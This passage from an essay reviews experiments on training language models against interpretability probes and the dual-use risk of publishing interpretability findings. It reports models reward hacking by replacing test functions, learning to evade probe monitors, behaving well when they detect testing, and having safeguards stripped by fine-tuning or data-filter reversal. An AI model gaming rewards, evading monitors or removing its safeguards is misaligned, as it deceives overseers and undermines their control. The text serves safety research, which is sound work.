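They also tested whether the loss penalty could keep a model from becoming more toxic when trained on toxic comments. Ordinary training raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, and training with the penalty still raised it to 35%. In separate runs with ten probes, making the penalty up to 1,000 times as heavy brought no consistent improvement. After training with the penalty, the probe used in training had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 after ordinary training. A retrained probe scored 0.973.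 The penalty did little harm to detection, but it also did little to change the model's behavior, so this is a weak test of the danger that training against a probe hides bad behavior.

### What Goodfire's 58% consists of

Goodfire's experiment on hallucinations, reported in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), used the reward method on a larger model, Gemma-3-12B. One probe found factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimated whether each claim was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, the model had to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes graded the retractions and corrections, and their scores became the reward.

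The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Out of every 100 false claims that the original model would have made:

- 10 disappeared because the trained model made fewer false claims even without the probes' help.
- 35 disappeared because the system inserted corrections as the model wrote, and the model made fewer mistakes in the rest of the answer.
- 13 remained in the first draft, but the model then corrected or retracted them.

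The other 42 remained. Part of the 58% reduction also comes from generating 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim and using the probes to choose one. If the system leaves the corrections out of the text while the model is writing, the total reduction is 31%. The untrained model achieves about the same reduction when the system flags its mistakes and inserts its corrections. Roughly half of the 58% therefore didn't require training on a probe, and the 10% is the best measure of how much the model's own behaviour changed.

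The reward probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training couldn't raise its score by changing its own activations. Prasad and colleagues also multiplied the score by ratings for clarity and relevance, to discourage odd wording that might make the probes less accurate.

There is fairly good evidence that the model improved and did not just learn to score well on the probes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web, judged the final answers. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), so it had not become more accurate by making fewer claims. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by two points, and its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by a point or less. The reward probes chose corrections as well from the trained model's own activations as from the frozen copy's.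 Goodfire's shorter article, also titled *Features as Rewards*, calls this "only a first data point" for keeping interpretability useful as a test.

One weakness is that Gemini also labeled the examples used to train the probes. A false claim that Gemini tends to accept could get past both the probes and the final evaluation. Prasad and colleagues checked many of the labels by hand, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

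Developers have a strong financial reason to use the method. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that using Gemini to check the facts instead would have cost about $344,000.

### Cheating on programming problems

Models can also learn to reward hack, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring to earn reward without doing the task. *Steering RL Training* (2025), by ariaw and co-authors, compares ways to prevent this. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a deliberate flaw that let the model replace the function that tested its code. The model almost never did this before training, but it learned to after 80 to 100 training steps. By the end of training, it cheated on 79% of the test problems.

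Penalizing answers that a probe flagged reduced reward hacking to 0% in all three runs, even though the probe classified only about 80% of answers correctly during training. A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy did worse, and one of its three runs ended in reward hacking. *Steering RL Training* suggests the probe may have done better because it detected early signs of cheating as well as the cheating itself. Discarding flagged answers instead of penalizing them also helped, but one of those three runs still ended in reward hacking.

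Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) revisited the problem in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using ten runs for each method, and got much worse results. Most runs with a probe penalty ended in reward hacking, and the models solved slightly fewer problems than before training.

The difference probably comes largely from the probes' training data. The 2025 probe learned from examples of this particular cheat, whereas the main probe in 2026 learned from other kinds of data. When Wong and colleagues made a probe from examples of the cheat in three earlier runs, it prevented reward hacking in repeats of those runs and also worked in seven new ones. A developer who already knows what the bad behavior looks like can therefore do much better, but could often just fix the scoring instead.

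In some training setups, including those seven new runs, the model has learned to evade detection by the probe. This can happen even when no gradient passes through the probe. The probe may then stop working as a monitor for the developer while the model's behavior still looks good.

Wong and colleagues use the size of the rewards to explain why accuracy matters. Code that ran earned 0.5, passing the tests earned another 3, and a flag cost 3. If a monitor is right 90% of the time and honest attempts succeed 35% of the time, the average rewards are:

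$$\text{cheating: } 3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$$

$$\text{honest attempt: } 0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$$

An honest attempt earns more in this case. But with a monitor that is right 70% of the time, cheating would earn 1.4 and an honest attempt 0.65. Under these rules, honest attempts earn more than cheating if the monitor's accuracy is above $1 - s/2$, where $s$ is the success rate of honest attempts. At a success rate of 35%, the monitor needs to be right more than 82.5% of the time. If honest attempts always succeeded, a monitor that is right more than half the time would be enough.

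This assumes that the monitor's mistakes are random. Real monitors make mistakes in patterns that a model can learn. Simulated monitors with random mistakes did as well as or better than real ones that were more accurate before training. But the prediction about success rates was right. All the unmonitored runs on the hardest problems ended in reward hacking, compared with 60% on an easier set, so giving a model tasks it can do honestly helps even without a probe.

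A heavier penalty also reduces the reward for cheating, but it can ruin the training. When Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's reading, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers. A penalty half the normal size was too weak to prevent reward hacking. The researchers recommend discarding flagged answers when the monitor is a probe, because this left the probe's readings reliable. In some runs, the model still learned to cheat.

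### Why the hallucination results differ

Wong and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to write short biographies, with rewards for detail, accuracy and quality. The model learned to add false details because the extra detail raised its reward more than the inaccuracy lowered it. Penalizing passages that a probe flagged made no difference. Improvements to the method, including discarding flagged passages and using a more sensitive probe, reduced hallucination by only 9 percentage points. Using a more capable language model to judge the text, with a lower threshold, reduced it by 86 points.

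The incentives in the two experiments were different, so this result need not contradict Goodfire's. Goodfire's model could earn a high reward by admitting that a claim was unreliable, whereas Wong's lost reward whenever it left out an impressive detail it had invented. In terms of the hypothetical example, honesty earned close to full reward in Goodfire's experiment and much less in Wong's.

The probes also differed. Goodfire trained its probes on Gemma's own answers to the same kinds of questions and ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the model. Wong and colleagues trained theirs on other data and read the activations of the model being trained, which they consider more realistic for large training runs. Their probe caught 68% of hallucinations in its own training data, but only about 30% of those that appeared as the biographies got worse. The experiments differed in too many ways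 to tell which difference mattered most.

A third experiment, on medical questions, was more encouraging. The patient suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time, and the model earned partial reward for agreeing with a wrong one. An ordinary probe penalty did not reduce this flattery. With easier questions, a lower threshold and flagged answers discarded, it fell by 22 points, to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward. Accuracy fell by about one point.

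### Frozen probes and updated ones

If the activations change during training, a developer can keep updating the probe to match. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares this with leaving the probe frozen. Unlike Goodfire, the researchers let gradients pass through the probe, so the training pressure was more direct. They used a Llama model whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had been removed and a Mistral model whose tendency to refuse them had always been weak.

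The frozen probes failed in the way critics of the practice expect. Their penalty fell to zero, but the models kept helping with harmful requests, scoring above 0.40 on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). When the researchers updated the probes after every training step, the harmful behavior fell substantially, with little loss of general ability.

However, the models did not learn to refuse harmful requests. At most 1% of their answers to these requests were explicit refusals. They often misread the request as something innocent, and answered one request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers, particularly from the Mistral model, were broken text. A probe can penalize harmful content, but it doesn't specify what a good answer would be. Training removed much of the harm rather than hiding it, but also introduced some new faults.

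Updating the probes also barely weakened detection. New simple probes detected harmfulness with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 after training, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 before.

Those figures come from labeled examples in a fixed dataset. They show that the trained model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless text, but not that a probe would catch whatever harmful answers the model still gives. The paper also doesn't establish what would happen under stronger optimization of the kind a company might use on a leading model.

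### Conditions for safer use

The Aether researcher's July 2026 review considers training on internals acceptable under some conditions. Its reading of the earlier experiments supports these four:

- The probe supplies a score, and no gradient passes through it.
- The model can easily find honest answers that earn a high reward.
- The penalties for triggering the probe, and for moving too far from the original model, are large enough to make honesty the better choice.
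- The developer keeps uncorrelated measures for testing.

The condition about gradients now looks less important than the review suggests. Most of Wong and colleagues' runs with an ordinary probe went wrong even though they met it, while the September experiment with updated probes got good results without meeting it. The choice of formula doesn't make a setup safe, though developers still have reason to avoid the more direct pressure.

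The condition about honest answers has the most support, since it fits Goodfire's success, the poor results on biographies and the benefit of easier programming problems. Developers can also check it before training starts by measuring how often the model can earn the reward honestly. The condition about penalties is harder to apply. Wong and colleagues, whose results came out after the review, found that one penalty was too weak, while another that was four times as heavy and proportional to the probe's reading sometimes wrecked the model.

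The review also argues that probes are better for training than monitors that read a model's written reasoning. A developer can fit a new probe to the changed activations if training makes the old one unreliable, but if training on written reasoning teaches a model to stop writing down its plans, no monitor can recover them from the text. Most of the retrained probes in these experiments worked well, though new probes reached only 0.770 after Wehner and Fritz trained with a text classifier.

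### From toxicity and factual errors to deception

Toxicity and factual errors are convenient to study because somebody can check for them from the text alone. A classifier can judge whether a reply is toxic, and a model with web access can look up a date. Deception also depends on what the model believes, since a model can say something false by mistake or use a true statement to mislead. This makes it harder to label a probe's training examples and to tell whether training against the probe worked.

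Wehner and Fritz expect probes to be more useful for deception than for toxicity, because text classifiers already work well for toxicity. That is a good reason to hope the method carries over to deception, but it isn't evidence that it does. The best evidence is an experiment on honesty with Qwen3-14B, also reported in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. The researchers trained the probes on cases where a model had been told to lie or to tell the truth. They then used MASK, a benchmark that elicits a model's beliefs and then tests whether the model contradicts them under pressure. In one prompt, a user demands an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original model wrote the article, while the trained model objected that the animal was real.

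The honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. The answers stayed coherent, unlike many of those in the harmfulness experiment, and new probes still detected dishonesty in labeled examples with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. The researchers trained the model on instructed lies and tested it on lies told under pressure, so the improvement carried over to a different kind of lie. However, the test had only 100 prompts, and the researchers selected versions of the model by their scores on it, which probably exaggerates the gains somewhat.

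In all these cases, a user wanted the lie. The model had no aim of its own to protect, and it lost little by dropping the lie. But a model that deceives its developer to keep a goal, or to hide that it cheated on a task, might lose the reward for the task if it told the truth. The condition with the most evidence behind it, that honesty should be well rewarded, is therefore likely to fail where the model has the most to gain from deception.

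Developers could partly fix this by rewarding a model for admitting that it failed or cheated. The reward for confessing would have to be smaller than the reward for solving the task, or the model would learn to cheat and then confess. Developers would also need a way to tell true confessions from false ones, which is easy when they planted the scoring flaw themselves and much harder when they don't know what the model has done.

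A more direct experiment would start with a model that has a planted hidden goal, like the one Anthropic's auditors examined. Researchers could train it against a deception probe, then ask auditors who don't know what the goal is to look for it with other tools. If the model no longer acted on the goal even when doing so would earn it more reward, the case for using the method against deception would be much stronger. If the auditors found the goal intact, the researchers would at least know that the other tools still worked. The worst result would be a model that still pursued the goal when no tool detected it, which the researchers would recognize only because they had planted the goal.

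## Do published findings help attackers more than defenders?

Developers train models against probes to make them behave better, but attackers can use the same published research to make them behave worse. If researchers publish the mechanism that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, attackers learn what to disable. Researchers have already located such mechanisms in open-weight models, and other people have since released modified versions that no longer refuse.

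Research on refusal is only one example of work that attackers can use. Barez and colleagues call interpretability methods "inherently dual-use", because the techniques that let researchers monitor and change a model also let attackers get around its safeguards. If the features a developer monitors become public, attackers can look for inputs that don't activate them. A method for correcting a false belief in a model can also insert one, and steering can worsen a model's behavior as easily as improve it.

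### What each kind of attacker can do with the knowledge

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so its users can only send it inputs and read its replies. They can't disable a mechanism even if they know where it is. They have to find wording that doesn't trigger it, and a description of the model's internals helps with that only indirectly. The developer can also see what they send and close their accounts. Users learn very little from knowing that Google uses probes to monitor Gemini. They would learn more from a particular probe's weights, but they still couldn't see the activations that the probe reads.

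Attackers can act directly on a finding about a model's internals if they have its weights, whether they downloaded an open-weight model or stole the weights of a closed one. They can read the model's activations, change its parameters and try as many changes as they like in private. They can also run the model without any separate program the developer supplies to screen out dangerous requests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the freedom to modify the model as the defining challenge of open-weight safety.

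Insiders at an AI company may already have access to the weights and know about safeguards the company has never described publicly. Publication adds little to what they know about their own company's models, though a general method might still help them. Keeping findings inside the company does not protect against insiders.

### When disclosure favors defense

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) propose a way to judge whether publishing AI research helps the people who misuse it more than the people who try to stop them. They ask whether attackers and defenders would each get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from others in their group, and whether they could understand and apply it. They also ask how many more people would work on a solution after publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it would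 be to get everyone to adopt it.

Publication makes the most difference to attackers who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose 1,000 people want to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and 10 could work out how on their own, 90 could do it by following a research paper, and 900 could only run a finished program. Publishing a paper would help 90 people, while publishing a finished program would help 990.

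But if one of the ten posts a modified model online, all 1,000 can download it, whether or not anyone has published a paper. So with open-weight models, publication may often affect how soon attackers get what they want more than whether they get it. Publishing the idea but withholding the code therefore offers less protection than the first calculation suggests.

Researchers often justify publishing a result by saying that someone else would soon have published it. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument. They want researchers to ask what decision the whole field should make, because if everyone assumed that someone else would publish, the field would never hold anything back. The same problem affects some versions of the counterfactual argument about capabilities.

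Whether published findings help attackers more than defenders depends on the field. Programmers can often write a patch that completely fixes a reported software flaw within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Disclosure therefore tends to help defenders, at least once the software's maker has had time to prepare. By contrast, when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Nuclear research is a more extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

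Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their framework leaves out the other benefits of open science, so they don't claim that researchers should withhold all of this work.

Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits. When criminals imitated a chief executive's voice by phone, they exploited people's tendency to trust a familiar voice, which nobody can patch. This reason mostly doesn't apply to findings about a model's internals, because the weakness is in the model and its developer can at least try to fix it. Their questions are still the right ones to ask about these findings, but they have to be answered separately.

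### Whether a developer can patch a model

The developer of a hosted model can easily deliver a fix to every user at once, but making the fix is hard. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but nobody wrote the mechanism that makes a model refuse. The developer usually has to train the model further on examples of the attack, which may stop that attack but leave similar ones working.

One explanation is that this kind of training changes fairly little. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 study which found that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of texts) typically adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities without changing the abilities themselves. An attacker who gets past the wrapper can therefore still use those abilities. Such a patch is worth having, but it is much less complete than a software patch.

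Nobody can recall an open-weight model, either. The International AI Safety Report says that once people can download a model's weights, there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". The developer can release a safer version, but attackers can keep using the old one, which will become less attractive only as better models appear.

Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers who discover how a deployed model fails work with its developer on a fix before publishing the details. Computer security researchers call this responsible disclosure, and it should work fairly well for hosted models. If thousands of people have already downloaded an open-weight model, the delay gives the developer time to improve the next version but does little about the copies in use.

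### Whether attackers need the research

A better argument for publication is that attackers who can use these findings don't need them. According to O'Brien and colleagues, by 2025 people could consistently undo safeguards added after a model's main training by fine-tuning it for several hundred steps or fewer. This requires suitable examples and some skill, but no knowledge of circuits or features.

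Fine-tuning can sometimes disable a safeguard even without harmful examples. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes harmful text. They then fine-tuned the protected model on Wikipedia articles, and the safeguard quickly stopped working. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could accidentally remove a safeguard the same way.

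For open-weight models, interpretability gives attackers another way to remove safeguards, which they can already do cheaply by fine-tuning. It may lower the cost further or reduce the skill required, which would let some more people carry out these attacks. People attacking a hosted model can't fine-tune it freely, so they have more to learn from published findings, but they also have fewer ways to use them.

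This could change if safeguards improve. If developers found a safeguard that withstood fine-tuning, a paper explaining which part of the model to disable would help attackers far more than such a paper does now. The case for withholding the paper would be much stronger, particularly if developers had already released models that relied on the safeguard.

### What defenders learn from the same findings

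Both attackers and defenders could use the findings of *Dissecting the Black Box* (Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann, 2026), which stud how a small open-weight model from Google decides whether code has a security flaw. The paper traces the model's computations on 472 code samples and finds that the model relies mainly on attention heads that recognize safe patterns. When these heads don't respond, the model calls the code vulnerable. Disabling just 20 neurons halved its detection accuracy.

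This study seems to help defenders more than attackers. Defenders learn that the model may miss a flaw in code that otherwise looks safe, and may raise false alarms about safe code written in an unfamiliar style. They also learn which parts of the model to test and strengthen. Attackers learn which few parts to disable, but someone who can alter a company's code scanner could switch it off instead.

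Developers of hosted models have also benefited in other ways. Google monitors Gemini with probes, and Anthropic used steering to discover that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been behaving well partly because it recognized when it was being tested. Both uses depend on the developer controlling the model. Google's probes run on its own servers, where outsiders can't remove them, whereas anyone who downloads a model can run it without probes.

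For hosted models, I think published findings help defenders more than attackers. For open-weight models, attackers probably gain more, but the gain is small as long as fine-tuning remains so effective.

Barez and colleagues oppose restricting interpretability research. They argue that open research lets independent people check findings and discover failures that would otherwise stay hidden, and that a better understanding of complex systems has often helped both attackers and defenders. The historical argument is weak because one side can gain more than the other, as the centrifuge example shows. The argument about independent checking is better, particularly since so many explanations of models' internals have turned out to be incomplete.

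Researchers would probably still hold back some harmful analyses, such as a detailed account of how to evade a monitor that a company is currently using. They could share it with only a few trusted people, which is a form of differential publishing.

Barez and colleagues also want developers to use several independent safeguards of different kinds, and to test them against people who know exactly how they work. If two safeguards each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only 1% of attacks get past both. If a published finding lets attackers evade one of them completely, 10% get through. But if both safeguards depend on the same feature, the finding may let every attack through. A developer who tests only against people who don't know about the feature would have no warning of this.

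### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Published findings about a model's internals should help attackers less against training data filtering than against a refusal mechanism. If a model never learned how to do something dangerous, understanding its internals can't help an attacker extract that knowledge, so the attacker has to supply it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They listed terms associated with dangerous biology and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. Their stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the texts used in the main stage of training. The milder one used a second program to check some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the models did about as well on unrelated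 tests as one trained on unfiltered data.

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related biology texts, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge either. But the models could still answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking, which works on activations, helped make up for this weakness of filtering. No combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

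O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right passage could also read it without the model. This is less reassuring if the attacker needs help understanding the passage or combining it with others, which more capable models are increasingly able to provide.

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* resists fine-tuning, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing it would cost less than $100 in computing. This assumes that the attacker already has a suitable collection of texts and knows how to fine-tune a language model, which may be greater obstacles than the price.

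Maiwald and colleagues experimented on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data, which made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their predictions about others. The effect was larger in larger models. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. This cost about $80 even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters and took at least three times as much computing to restore as one with 650 million.

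Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the result in *Deep Ignorance*. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they argue that removing information from a model does not guarantee that the model will be slow to relearn it. If they are right, an attacker still needs the dangerous material to fine-tune a filtered model, but developers can't count on that fine-tuning being slow.

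Developers may be able to do better by making the knowledge harder to learn as well as leaving it out. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical texts out of a model's training data and also trained the model to be worse at predicting such texts. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text as one trained with filtering alone. If the same multiple applied to the largest protein model, the cost of catching up would rise from about $80 to $1,600, which many attackers could still afford. Finding 20 times as much text might be a greater obstacle in a field where little of the dangerous material is public.

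Another method confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training. Knowing where the knowledge is stored helps the defender directly, because the developer can delete that part before release. Maiwald and colleagues note that this can produce two models, one for everyone that lacks the knowledge and one for trusted users that keeps it.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

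In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried removing training data on a very large scale. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of its new open-weight model so that the release wouldn't extend what freely available models could do. Moonshot compared several models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

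| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The released model failed twice as many tasks as the version trained without the cuts (19%, compared with 9.5%). But the new training had raised the score by 57.2 points over Kimi K3, and the cuts removed only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. Much of the remaining gain probably came from training in ordinary programming, since finding flaws to exploit takes many of the same skills as finding flaws to fix. A developer can remove facts about a dangerous virus without making a model much worse at other things, but removing hacking ability from a model that people want for its programming would be much harder.

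Moonshot also made its cuts later in training than O'Brien and colleagues did. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training, so the cuts presumably affected only what it learned after K3 and did not remove any hacking knowledge already in K3. The published scores are also for the model as released, and anyone with the weights and suitable material could train it further.

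Moonshot gave up some performance to make its model less useful to attackers, and the 9.5-point reduction is real. But an attacker who found the released model inadequate could download DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which scored higher on the same test.
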